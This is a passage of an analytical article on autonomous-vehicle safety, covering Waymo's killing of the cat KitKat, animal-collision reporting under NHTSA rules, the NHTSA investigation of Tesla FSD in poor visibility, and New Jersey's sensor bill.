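Waymo had given a shorter account in public on 30 October, saying that "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", according to Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site. That wording suggests the car had almost no time to react, but two people who had just left a nearby bar told the site that KitKat sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before he walked under it. The shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, released his security video in early December. Mission Local reported that it shows the cat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car left.

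Katherine Barna, a Waymo spokeswoman, told The New York Times for *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) that the company had watched the car's footage shortly after the death. Her description of it matched the shop's video. She said Waymo had left the pedestrian out of its public account to avoid suggesting that she was to blame. This explains the omission but not the word "darted". KitKat did move farther under the car just before it left, and Waymo may have meant that movement. Still, Waymo gave NHTSA the longer account in November, before the video came out, and did not correct the public one.

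Neighbours built a memorial to KitKat outside the shop, with candles, cat food and flowers. One card read "Kill a Waymo, save a cat" (Briefly, *San Francisco's Mission District is mourning an iconic bodega cat*). A city supervisor called for legislation to let voters decide whether robotaxis may operate locally (KQED). On 4 November, an officer of the Teamsters union spoke at a press conference held outside the shop to demand local control (Mission Local). The Teamsters represent many people who drive for a living, so they had reasons to oppose robotaxis before KitKat died. Waymo promised to donate to an animal charity but declined to release its video.

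### The space under the car

Barna confirmed that Waymo's cars have no sensors on their undersides. She said the company designs them to have no blind spots around the vehicle, but, like human drivers, they cannot see the road beneath it.

Musk's grey kitten is a different problem, because it is ahead of a moving car and hard to distinguish from the road. KitKat was next to a stationary Waymo car, whose cameras evidently recorded him, since Waymo's footage showed the same events as the shop's. Waymo has not disclosed whether the software recognised a cat at the time, or whether it still took him into account once he was out of view. Better night vision would not have helped the software account for him while he was out of view.

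Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that Waymos lack "object permanence", the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight. She said they lose track of anything that goes under the car because they have no memory. That is too strong as a general claim, since driving software commonly keeps track of a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van. But software that does this can still have no rule for an animal under the car.

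A simple rule could keep the taxi stopped after an animal goes under it until the sensors detect the animal coming out on any side. The taxi would sometimes wait for a cat that had left unnoticed, so the software would need a way to end the wait, perhaps by asking a remote worker to look. Zeidan suggested sensors under the car that detect living things. Meg Brigman, who had crouched beside the car, wants them too, along with a way for people outside to communicate with the car.

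Brigman believes a human driver who saw someone kneeling at the bumper would have stopped to ask what was wrong. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told the Times that Waymo's cars predict people's movements well, but that this car probably could not determine why she was crouching. According to Barna, the car pulled away once she had moved out of its path. A taxi driver looking at a phone might also have pulled away, but Brigman could have shouted to the driver through the window.

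She had little time to do anything else. If the rear tyre was 2 metres behind KitKat and the car accelerated steadily to 5 miles per hour, the tyre reached him in about 1.8 seconds. The official way for a bystander to report a problem was to scan a code on the outside of the car that opened a web page of contact details.

*The Death of KitKat*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that driverless cars do worst in the last two feet beside the kerb, where people and animals behave less predictably than traffic. Every taxi ride begins and ends there. A Tesla without an underside sensor would have the same blind area beneath it as a Waymo.

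### The dog in Austin

Tesla's one well-documented animal collision happened in daylight. At 1:08 p.m. on a partly cloudy day in September 2025, a Robotaxi Model Y carrying a safety monitor but no passengers was approaching a green light in the middle lane of a three-lane street in Austin. According to Tesla's report, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, a dog ran into the intersection from the right. The car slowed and steered left, then slowed further and moved left within its lane as the dog kept coming. The dog hit the bottom of the front right bumper, and the impact pushed the dog into the path of a van.

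Tesla's account ends with the dog reappearing behind the van, running away from the street, then turning round and running back towards it. IT之家 wrote that the dog appeared unhurt, but Tesla did not say so, and an injured dog can still run. The form's entry "No Injured Reported" doesn't show whether the dog was hurt, because Waymo's form for KitKat has the same entry.

This collision is poor evidence about night driving. The car evidently detected the dog, since it braked and steered in response. Tesla says the car was travelling at 27 miles per hour. Under the earlier assumptions, it would need about 16 metres to stop from that speed. Tesla does not say how far away the dog was when the car first reacted, so we cannot tell whether a faster response would have prevented the collision. It also does not say whether the monitor did anything.

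The form also contradicts the narrative. It lists the car's movement before the crash as "Stopped", although the car was travelling at 27 miles per hour and kept going. When Electrek first reported the crash in 2025, Tesla had redacted the whole narrative, so readers could see the misleading entry but not the description that corrects it. Tesla filed a public version of the narrative in March 2026. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) covered it in May along with the company's other newly released narratives, most of which describe other vehicles hitting a Robotaxi.

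### Other collisions

The federal data contain several more collisions between Waymos and pets. The table sets four of them beside KitKat and the Austin dog.

| Month | Car and city | Local time | Speed | How the animal came into the car's path | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Waymo, Austin | 2:45 a.m. | 16 mph | From in front of a parked vehicle | Platform Aeronaut |
| September 2025 | Tesla, Austin | 1:08 p.m. | 27 mph | Ran into an intersection | Platform Aeronaut |
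| September 2025 | Waymo, Austin | 11:34 p.m. | 26 mph | From behind a parked vehicle | Platform Aeronaut |
| October 2025 | Waymo, San Francisco | 11:40 p.m. | 5 mph | Under the stopped car | Platform Aeronaut |
| November 2025 | Waymo, San Francisco | 8:17 p.m. | 20 mph | Not described | Platform Aeronaut |
| June 2026 | Waymo, San Francisco | 11:18 p.m. | 16 mph | From between two parked cars | Platform Aeronaut |

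All five Waymo collisions happened after dark, but in three of them a parked vehicle had hidden the animal. Better sensors cannot help the car stop in time if the animal comes out within its stopping distance, about 15 metres at 26 miles per hour. Driving more slowly past parked cars could help, and both of Waymo's September collisions happened on narrow streets with cars parked on both sides. In June 2026 the Waymo was already braking and moving left when the dog reached it, and the dog's leash ended up under the front right tyre.

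The November collision is the only one of the six in which the car may have failed to detect an animal in plain view. The animal was probably the small dog that a Waymo car hit on 30 November. A passenger described the collision on Reddit, and Waymo told reporters that the dog was unleashed and in the roadway, according to Futurism. Barna later said the dog had died. Waymo told NHTSA only that the front right side of the car made contact with an animal in the car's lane. It did not mention braking, a parked car or a sudden movement, so the car may have failed to detect the dog, or Waymo may have left such details out.

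On 21 May 2023, a Waymo with a test driver at the wheel killed a small dog on Toland Street in San Francisco. According to CarExpert, the driver did not see the dog, and the software detected it but the car still hit it. Guzman (2023) reported in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'* that Waymo sent condolences to the dog's unknown owner. The company described the collision as unavoidable. Six weeks later, a Cruise robotaxi injured a Labrador, according to Changing Lanes.

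These cases are not a representative sample, because KitKat's death made people more alert to such collisions, as the Times pointed out, and pets with owners are much more likely to make the news than strays. But the cases show that low contrast is only one of several failures that can kill an animal, and none of the documented collisions clearly involved a grey kitten on grey tarmac.

### Musk's 5.4 million cats

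Four days after KitKat died, Musk reposted a claim by an account called Whole Mars that cars hit 5.4 million cats a year in the United States, that 97 percent of them die, and that autonomy would dramatically reduce the number. He added, "True, many pets will be saved by autonomy", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wades Into the Debate Over Robotaxis Killing Cats*. Gizmodo said that nobody really knows whether it would.

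The figure of 5.4 million goes back at least to Animal People, an American newspaper on animal protection, which used it in advice to drivers about avoiding roadkill. The newspaper gave it as the number of cats that cars kill each year and compared it with deaths in animal shelters, but offered no count or method to support it. Later websites, such as FAQcats, give it as the number of cats hit. The repost used that version and applied a death rate to it, although the original figure counted only deaths.

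The figure of 5.4 million cats killed by cars each year is hard to check. Scientific American gives an estimate of 114 million cats in the contiguous United States, 84 million of them pets. At that rate, cars would kill about one cat in 21 each year.

British figures suggest a lower number than Musk's. According to TransportXtra, the insurer Petplan estimated that cars hit about 230,000 cats a year in the United Kingdom, which has about 11 million owned cats. At the same rate, roughly 2 percent, cars would hit about 1.8 million American pet cats a year, a third of Musk's figure. The comparison is rough because Americans drive more, many keep their cats indoors, and an insurer has little way of counting strays.

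The claim that 97 percent die is even weaker. ProtectaPet's *What to Do If You Run Over a Cat* (2017) puts the proportion at 25 percent. ProtectaPet sells cat fencing and gives no source either, so its figure is no more reliable, but the gap between the two figures shows how little anyone has measured the death rate. Counting vets' patients overstates survival, because cats that die in the road never reach the vet, and counting bodies understates it. The Royal Veterinary College (2018) noted that information on cats' risk of being hit had been limited until its own study.

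Cars certainly kill many cats, and Musk could be right that autonomy will save some. But the figure he reposted is of unclear origin and its meaning has been changed. It cannot show how driverless cars compare, which would also require the robotaxis' own rate. A year after calling autonomy a way to save pets, Musk named avoiding pets at night as the main problem Tesla still had to solve.

### Which animal collisions reach the regulator

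Companies report robotaxi crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow or involves hitting a "vulnerable road user", which the order defines as a person. A collision that kills only a cat therefore does not normally require a five-day report.

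Companies include less serious crashes in a monthly report if they damage property. The damage does not have to exceed $1,000 if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved. American law generally treats a pet as its owner's property, which gives companies a reason to report an injured one. But the order's definitions do not mention animals, so it is unclear how the order applies to strays and wildlife. A company could argue that running over a raccoon or a stray kitten is not a reportable crash if nobody owns the animal and the car is undamaged.

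The companies' entries reflect this uncertainty. Waymo put "No Injured Reported" for KitKat, "Property Damage" for the San Francisco dogs and "Unknown" for the apparent cat in Austin. Anyone counting animal collisions has to use the separate field for what the car hit and then read the narratives.

A company also has no duty to report a collision until it receives notice, which can come from the car's data, a passenger, a bystander or the press. If an empty robotaxi runs over a kitten at 3 a.m. and its software doesn't detect it, the company may receive no notice. The data are therefore most likely to omit the kind of collision Musk was talking about.

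Tesla's much larger fleet of customers' cars adds almost nothing to the record. For driver-assistance systems such as FSD (Supervised), NHTSA's order requires a report only after a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a strike on a vulnerable road user. If a customer's Tesla hits a cat with the software on, Tesla does not have to report it unless the crash also meets one of those conditions.

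Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the crash narrative. NHTSA also withholds the exact day and other identifying details, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Redacting the narrative hinders the study of animal collisions most, because usually only the narrative records whether the animal was hidden and whether the car braked. TechSpot cited the Austin collision as an example of how little Tesla's redacted reports disclosed.

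Companies no longer have to report every trivial contact, so a change in the number of animal reports from before June 2025 to after it may reflect the new rules rather than the cars' driving.

### Why there is no fair rate yet

No comparable record exists of the animals that human drivers hit. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that more than half of all US crashes are never reported to police. The usual threshold for reporting damage is $1,000, and hitting a cat rarely causes that much. In Britain, drivers must report hitting a dog but not a cat. According to the Times, human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, but this figure cannot serve as a baseline without a reliable count of unreported deaths.

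Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. If they hit 5.4 million cats in that time, they hit about 1.6 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would hit roughly 440 cats over the 271 million driverless miles that Waymo had completed by June 2026. The British percentage would give about 145, so the estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Both numbers are far above the handful of well-documented cases. Waymo's cars may be much better at avoiding cats, most of their collisions may go unrecorded, or the human estimates may be far too high. The available data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

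Tesla has too little data for a useful comparison with Waymo. By early November 2025 its Robotaxis had driven 250,000 miles, according to Electrek, with one reported animal collision. That is four per million miles, but a single collision is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 22 per million miles. Tesla's cars also carried human monitors then, who may have prevented other collisions. Waymo's cars run all night, which makes the two fleets even harder to compare.

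In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to require mileage figures, explaining that it had not designed the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The programme's purpose is to find defects, and NHTSA can ask a company for mileage once it opens an investigation.

A fair comparison of robotaxis with human drivers would start with a full count of contacts with animals above a certain size, whether or not the animals had owners. Companies could find some of the contacts they missed by checking a random sample of night video and inspecting the undersides of cars at the depot. Researchers would also need each fleet's mileage by street, hour and season, because the Royal Veterinary College found that cats are most likely to be in collisions in autumn. To measure human drivers, researchers could put cameras on ordinary taxis working the same streets at the same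 hours and apply the same definition of a collision.

If the human rate were 1.6 cats per million miles, a robotaxi fleet that hit half as many would need to drive about 14 million miles for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is a small part of Waymo's total mileage but about 38 times the distance Tesla had reported by July 2026.

Counting encounters would give an answer sooner. For each animal that entered the road within, say, 40 metres of the car, researchers could record when the software detected it, whether the car could still have stopped, and whether it did. A fleet would then not look worse just because it met more cats. Near misses would also count as evidence, but NHTSA does not collect them. In the same notice, it rejected a proposal to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies.

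## The US investigation of Tesla's software in poor visibility

NHTSA uses companies' crash reports to look for defects, and in October 2024 it began investigating FSD because of four of them. In each case a customer's Tesla had crashed with the software on after driving into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and NHTSA recorded an injury in another crash. The investigation has since expanded from about 2.4 million cars to 3.2 million and was still open in early December 2026.

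The investigation concerns customers' cars with a driver at the wheel. It also concerns cameras whose view is partly obscured, whereas the kitten in Musk's statement is a problem even for cameras that are working normally.

### The crash on Interstate 17

The pedestrian was Johna Story, 71. On the afternoon of 27 November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and Story and another person got out to help direct traffic. Just after 5 p.m., with the sun a few degrees above the horizon, a Tesla Model Y hit the 4Runner and Story, according to the police account in *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*. She died at the scene. NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, probably because it was past midnight in Universal Time.

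Video from the Tesla shows low sun hiding the road ahead, according to Carscoops. But there were other signs of trouble: a car in the right lane slowed down, vehicles were standing on the shoulder, and a bystander was waving at traffic to slow. The Tesla veered left and then back before the impact. Its driver told police that by the time he saw the stopped cars he had "no place to go to avoid them".

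Police did not charge him, because the sun had been in his eyes, and they said glare had contributed to the first collision too. People can also crash in such light when driving without the software, but a driver blinded by the sun knows it and can slow down. NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla's software can do the same.

Neither the driver nor the officers mentioned FSD in the police report. The evidence that the software was on comes from the crash report Tesla filed with NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash. Tesla may have learned late that the software was on. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. The settlement did not establish whether the software was at fault.

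Radar might have helped, since glare does not affect radio waves and a 4Runner returns a strong echo. But ordinary car radar gives false alarms, and the software might have filtered out the echo as one of them.

The other crashes are hard to describe in the same detail because NHTSA's summaries identify most of them only by report number, and companies can have the narratives redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports the same difficulty with more recent deaths.

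### How the case grew

NHTSA investigates a suspected defect in two main stages. In a preliminary evaluation, it collects reports and questions the manufacturer. If it is still concerned, it opens an engineering analysis and examines the design and the tests much more closely. In this case, the preliminary evaluation ran from 17 October 2024 to 18 March 2026, when the engineering analysis began.

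By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, according to its closing summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One person had died and one had been injured. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* reports two injuries and one death, probably because NHTSA's form counts the fatal crash among two "injury incidents". The number of cars under investigation rose by about 794,000, largely because NHTSA added the 2025 and 2026 model years.

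NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. In Tesla's answers, the agency found more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A car or truck is much larger than a kitten, so this was a worse failure of detection than the one Musk described. NHTSA presents these findings as grounds for concern and has not yet declared a defect.

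Tesla had started work on a fix, an update to how the software detects impaired cameras, the day after it reported Story's death. It told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

Nine crashes are few for 3.2 million cars, but the true number is probably higher. Tesla said that limits in its data and labels had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this led to under-reporting. The count also leaves out every time a driver noticed the glare and braked. However, NHTSA listed no owner complaints when it opened the second stage.

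NHTSA also narrowed the suspected defect. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described it as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to" reduced visibility. By March 2026, it was a failure to detect that the cameras were impaired and warn the driver appropriately. To establish this narrower defect, NHTSA doesn't have to show that cameras are inadequate without radar or lidar, and Tesla could in principle fix it with earlier warnings.

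### How software can notice an impaired camera

Tesla built its first system for detecting impaired cameras in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar. The company has not explained publicly how the system works, but software can look for several fairly simple signs of impairment.

In low sun, many pixels collect as many electrons as they can hold, so they all have the maximum value. Software can count these pixels and check whether they cover the road ahead. Dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the picture while the scene moves.

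Fog reduces the contrast of distant objects more than that of near ones. If it hides everything beyond 50 metres, a lane marking 10 metres away keeps about 46 percent of its contrast, and one 25 metres away about 14 percent. Tesla's software has processed millions of lane markings in clear weather, so it could estimate the visibility from how faded nearby markings look, and slow the car before anything appears. A driver who takes two seconds to respond must stay below about 36 miles per hour to stop within 50 metres.

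A grey kitten produces none of these signs. In the earlier example, it covered 400 of the picture's 5 million pixels, or 0.008 percent. The lane markings, kerbs and parked cars all look normal for that street at night. If the software misses the kitten, its output is the same as for an empty road, so nothing triggers a warning.

| What the camera faces | Effect on the picture | Can software notice the problem? | Within NHTSA's definition? |
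|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Part of the picture turns white | Yes, from the saturated pixels | Yes |
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Yes, from lane markings | Yes |
| Cloud of dust | Like fog, but sudden | Yes, but perhaps too late | Yes |
| Dim street | Every pixel collects less light | Yes, from the overall brightness | Usually not |
| Grey kitten on a dim street | A few hundred pixels barely differ from the road | Only that the street is dim | No |

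The definition, from NHTSA's letters to Tesla, covers conditions that "the vehicle cannot clear". NHTSA adds in a footnote that headlights may clear darkness, as wipers may clear rain. Ordinary night driving is therefore mostly outside the investigation, though glare from oncoming headlights could be within it.

Both problems occur together on dim streets. Tesla could treat poor light as a degraded state and slow the car without waiting for NHTSA to require it.

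### A warning the driver can use

In a supervised car, detecting poor visibility helps only if the driver has time to act. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels 29 metres every second. If the driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes hard, the car needs about 118 metres to stop, so the alert must come at least four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If the alert comes only one second before, the car will crash before the driver brakes.

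An early alert must rely on weaker evidence, so it will be false more often. Suppose that glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and that the software flags 95 percent of those minutes but also 1 percent of the clear ones. Only about 9 percent of its alerts would be correct, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them. If the software flagged 0.1 percent of the clear minutes instead, about half of its alerts would be correct.

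In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. It may have done so because drivers who have heard a dozen false chimes might ignore the next one. But a driver who is watching the road might easily miss a silent yellow message on the central screen. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of the effect on safety. It has also asked whether changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility caused the software to miss more real hazards.

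### The July 2026 questions

NHTSA made these requests in a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, which contains 24 questions. One is about Musk's photon count, which Tesla said in April 2025 had eliminated the loss of vision caused by glare. NHTSA asks which cars and software versions use it, and whether it would have helped in each of the crashes. The answers would test Musk's claim much better than the two pictures he posted, though only for glare.

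Another question concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had already handed it over during the first stage, although Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes NHTSA as demanding it. NHTSA now wants the emails, reports and test records behind the document. It considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

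The document is not public, so it is easy to read too much into its title. An engineer might have written it to argue for keeping radar, or to describe cases where radar had prevented a crash. Either would show that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but not that removing it was a mistake.

NHTSA also quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. When a user wrote that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk answered that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla has posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Both statements are hard to reconcile with the warnings in Tesla's own manuals. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes did not realise that the software was struggling or that they had to step in. A driver who believed these posts would have been slower to take over.

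NHTSA's question about detection range is the most relevant to Musk's problem. The agency asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. It does not ask for these distances at night or for small objects, so even a complete answer would not show how early a Tesla detects a kitten on a dark street.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, it asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the questions, including those on photon count and "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA agreed the next day and moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December, neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published the answers, and there was no sign of a recall or of NHTSA closing the case.

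Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the problem, according to TTNews. A machine-written Chinese article, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), says that version 15 of FSD, released in November, adjusts the car's speed better in bad weather. If this is right, it could help more than an earlier alert, because the car would slow down even if the driver did nothing. No crash rates have been published for either change.

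### What NHTSA can compel, and how long it takes

The United States has no federal regulations specifically about autonomous vehicles, according to KQED, so a defect investigation is one of the few ways for NHTSA to examine Tesla's software. The agency can require emails, drafts, test results, crash videos and mileage. A company that does not answer fully and on time can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also seek a court order.

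NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to Chakraborty (2026), and cannot force one simply by sending a letter. If it then finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel considers whether to force a recall, according to E&E News. NHTSA can also close an engineering analysis without finding a defect, so Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* slightly overstates how close Tesla is to a forced recall.

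A recall would not necessarily take any car off the road. Manufacturers can carry out a software recall by sending an update over the internet, and by October 2024 Tesla had already recalled FSD twice under pressure from NHTSA, according to Fortune (2024).

The stages vary too much in length for an average to be useful. The first stage of this investigation lasted 17 months. In NHTSA's earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, the first stage lasted about ten months and the second nearly two years. Tesla recalled about two million cars before that investigation ended. A third investigation, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, never went past the first stage. NHTSA opened it in 2022 and closed it in July 2026 because the agency had found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected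 braking* (2026). The current engineering analysis is less than nine months old, so it could easily run well into 2027.

### From customers' cars to Robotaxis

In May 2025, a month before the Robotaxi service opened, NHTSA used this investigation to question Tesla about its plans for the service. In *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), NHTSA said it understood that Tesla was basing the driverless system on FSD (Supervised), and asked how the two differed. The Robotaxi version of the Model Y has nearly the same cameras as a customer's car, so low sun or fog will obscure about as much of the picture. Findings about what the cameras can record in customers' cars should therefore mostly apply to the Robotaxi.

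The findings about warnings apply differently to an unsupervised car because it has no driver to warn. A fix that only alerted drivers earlier would not help it. The software must detect the problem and then slow down, pull over or stop. If it fails to detect the problem, the fault is more dangerous than in a customer's car. If it succeeds, the Robotaxi may be safer, since it does not have to wait two seconds for a distracted person to look up.

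Limiting where and when the Robotaxi drives helps with some of these conditions. Tesla can keep the fleet parked in thick fog, and at 35 miles per hour a car needs only about 25 metres to stop. But fog can form during a ride, and NHTSA asked whether Tesla would handle that differently from fog that is present at the start. Pulling over in fog is also dangerous, because the next driver may not see the stopped car.

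Even when the service closed at 10 p.m., its shorter hours in early October still included sunrise and sunset, when glare from the low sun is worst. To deal with the glare, Tesla would have to plan routes that do not face the sun, or drive more slowly on the ones that do.

NHTSA also asked in May 2025 whether Tesla had set each of its restrictions, including those on time of day, mainly for safety. Musk left this unclear when he mentioned pets and the new closing time together, and there appears to be no public answer to NHTSA's question. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports that when NHTSA sent another letter about the Robotaxi in July 2025, Tesla responded in meetings and asked for confidentiality.

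A recall might not cover the Robotaxis. The engineering analysis covers FSD Beta and FSD (Supervised) in cars that Tesla built for sale or lease, and it does not list the Cybercab. NHTSA is separately examining whether the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, meets federal safety standards, as Bode reported on the website Techdirt.

The Robotaxi fleet is also tiny compared with the 3.2 million customers' cars. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that NHTSA puts it at about 1,000 vehicles. Customers' cars had nine known crashes in poor visibility over several years. At the same rate per car, the Robotaxis would be expected to have about 0.003 such crashes in the same time. A taxi drives many more miles than a private car, but even 100 times that figure would be less than one crash. An absence of such crashes among Robotaxis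 would therefore be weak evidence of how well their software copes with glare or fog.

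## The New Jersey sensor bill and the European vote on Tesla's software

NHTSA can investigate Tesla's cameras after crashes, but no federal rule specifies which sensors a driverless car must carry. New Jersey legislators have proposed a state rule that would. In the European Union, national officials are considering whether to approve Tesla's supervised software, which relies on the same kind of cameras. Neither group had made a final decision by early December 2026.

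### What the New Jersey bill requires

New Jersey bill S1677 would create a three-year pilot programme for driverless cars and ban anyone from testing or running them in the state outside it. Its main sponsor is state senator Andrew Zwicker, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, and Gordon Johnson sponsors it with him. Robert Karabinchak, Clinton Calabrese and William Moen sponsor the Assembly's version, A3968.

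Section 4 of the bill's current text, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026), requires every car in the pilot to have "a camera system and two distinct sensing modalities". If the cameras fail, the extra sensors must be able to detect and track obstacles so that the car can avoid them while it comes to a safe stop.

The text does not name lidar or radar, though they are the obvious choices. It also does not define a sensing modality, so it is unclear whether a thermal camera would count as a separate modality or as part of the camera system. The microphones a Robotaxi uses to detect sirens would not qualify, because they cannot track a silent obstacle.

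The rule is written for a car whose cameras have failed. A camera that works normally but cannot distinguish a grey kitten from grey tarmac has not failed in the usual sense. The bill also does not specify what size of obstacle the extra sensors must detect, at what distance or in what light. If New Jersey accepted radar and a thermal camera, a company could comply without lidar. But a company that did install lidar would presumably use it all the time, so it would also help the car detect the kitten.

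The rule applies to cars at Levels 4 and 5, so it would bar Tesla's Robotaxis with their current sensors, even with a safety driver. Electrek's *New bill would ban Tesla’s camera-only Robotaxi, not Waymo* adds that the bill favours traditional controls, which would exclude the Cybercab. The bill itself requires only a way for a human driver to take over, and gives the brake, accelerator and steering wheel as examples.

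The sensor rule does not cover FSD (Supervised), but sellers of such software would have to describe its limits in writing and could not advertise it in a way that implies the car drives itself.

### The 50,000-mile condition

Before a company can remove the driver, its cars must complete 50,000 miles on New Jersey's public roads without being at fault in a major incident. This is a weak test because cars no safer than average human drivers would probably pass it. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. At that rate, a company's cars would have an 83 percent chance of finishing without an injury crash, and the human in the driver's seat would improve their chances further.

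The condition is even weaker for animals. The bill requires the miles to cover the conditions in which the company plans to operate, including time of day, but sets no minimum share at night. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 50,000 miles takes 2,500 hours. If a third of those hours were dark, and the cars met one hard-to-see animal per 1,000 hours of night driving, as in the earlier invented example, they would probably meet one or none.

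The New Jersey bill would require operators to report a crash to the state only under nearly the same conditions as NHTSA's five-day reports, so a company whose robotaxi killed a cat would normally not have to report it. Electrek overstates the requirement when it writes that operators would have to report every crash.

Other conditions in the bill would restrict every company. Each car would need at least $5 million of insurance and would have to stay out of school zones, construction zones and places with many pedestrian collisions. Robotaxis could use only designated highways. The state's transportation commissioner could also prohibit driverless operation in extreme weather and in other circumstances, which could presumably include darkness.

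### Who supports and opposes it

Waymo opposed an earlier version of the bill. In November 2025 Matt Walsh, who handles state and local policy for the company, said that version would put New Jersey "out of scope" for three years, according to a news report on Andrew Zwicker's website. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 3968* (2026), introduced in January, still required a person in the driver's seat of every car and had no rule about kinds of sensor.

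In May the Senate Transportation Committee adopted a new version of the bill that let companies remove the driver and added the sensor rule. All nine witnesses at the hearing supported it, including one from Waymo, as DiFilippo (2026) reported in *NJ Senate Committee Gives Driverless Cars Green Light*. Business groups still objected to the cost of the insurance and to the ban on driverless cars in areas with many pedestrians.

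The same revision therefore made New Jersey more attractive to Waymo and closed it to Tesla's current cars. Tesla calls the bill "anti-competitive favoritism" in *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, a campaign page for its customers. The order of events does not show that Waymo asked for the sensor rule, though it makes Tesla's suspicion understandable. According to Electrek, the framework follows recommendations from SAVE-US, a non-profit that wants tighter oversight of driverless cars. Zwicker denies that the bill is aimed at Tesla. The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors* reports that a Waymo ride in Phoenix convinced him that the technology is promising, but that he doubts cameras and software can yet handle everything a human driver can.

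Tesla also overstates its case. It tells customers that the bill bans it from New Jersey, but it could still sell cars and supervised software there, and could run robotaxis if it added sensors. It also says the bill has no pathway to commercial driverless service, but the text contains one. Tesla owners sent Zwicker about 4,000 emails in one day. Many of the owners were afraid of losing driver-assistance features that the sensor rule does not cover.

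Shua Sanchez, the campaign director of SAVE-US, told an Assembly committee that a mix of cameras, radar and lidar prevents crashes best. He argued that cars with many "tiny crashes" will eventually hit a person, according to the Trenton Journal's *New Jersey moves closer to driverless car testing*. His argument is plausible if the small crashes come from a general fault, such as software that ignores what its sensors detect, but less convincing if cars fail to detect kittens only because kittens are small and low in contrast.

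Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made a narrower claim, telling The Verge that a robotaxi needs lidar "to run 24/7 across the majority of public roads in New Jersey today". This leaves open whether cameras might be enough for a daytime service or a future night service.

The bill is not law. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that in late June both versions were with the committees that review spending. The Assembly's version had passed its first committee 4–0, with two abstentions, and FastDemocracy's *A 3968* lists a hearing on it for 23 June. Popa still described it as a bill in October. New York has a nearly identical bill. A proposal in Washington, D.C., would instead limit the number of robotaxis and tax each mile they drive, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026).

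### The European vote that did not take place

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) after testing it for more than 18 months on a track and public roads. RDW granted the approval under United Nations Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a driver who remains in control. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands, but other EU countries could choose to recognise it, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026).

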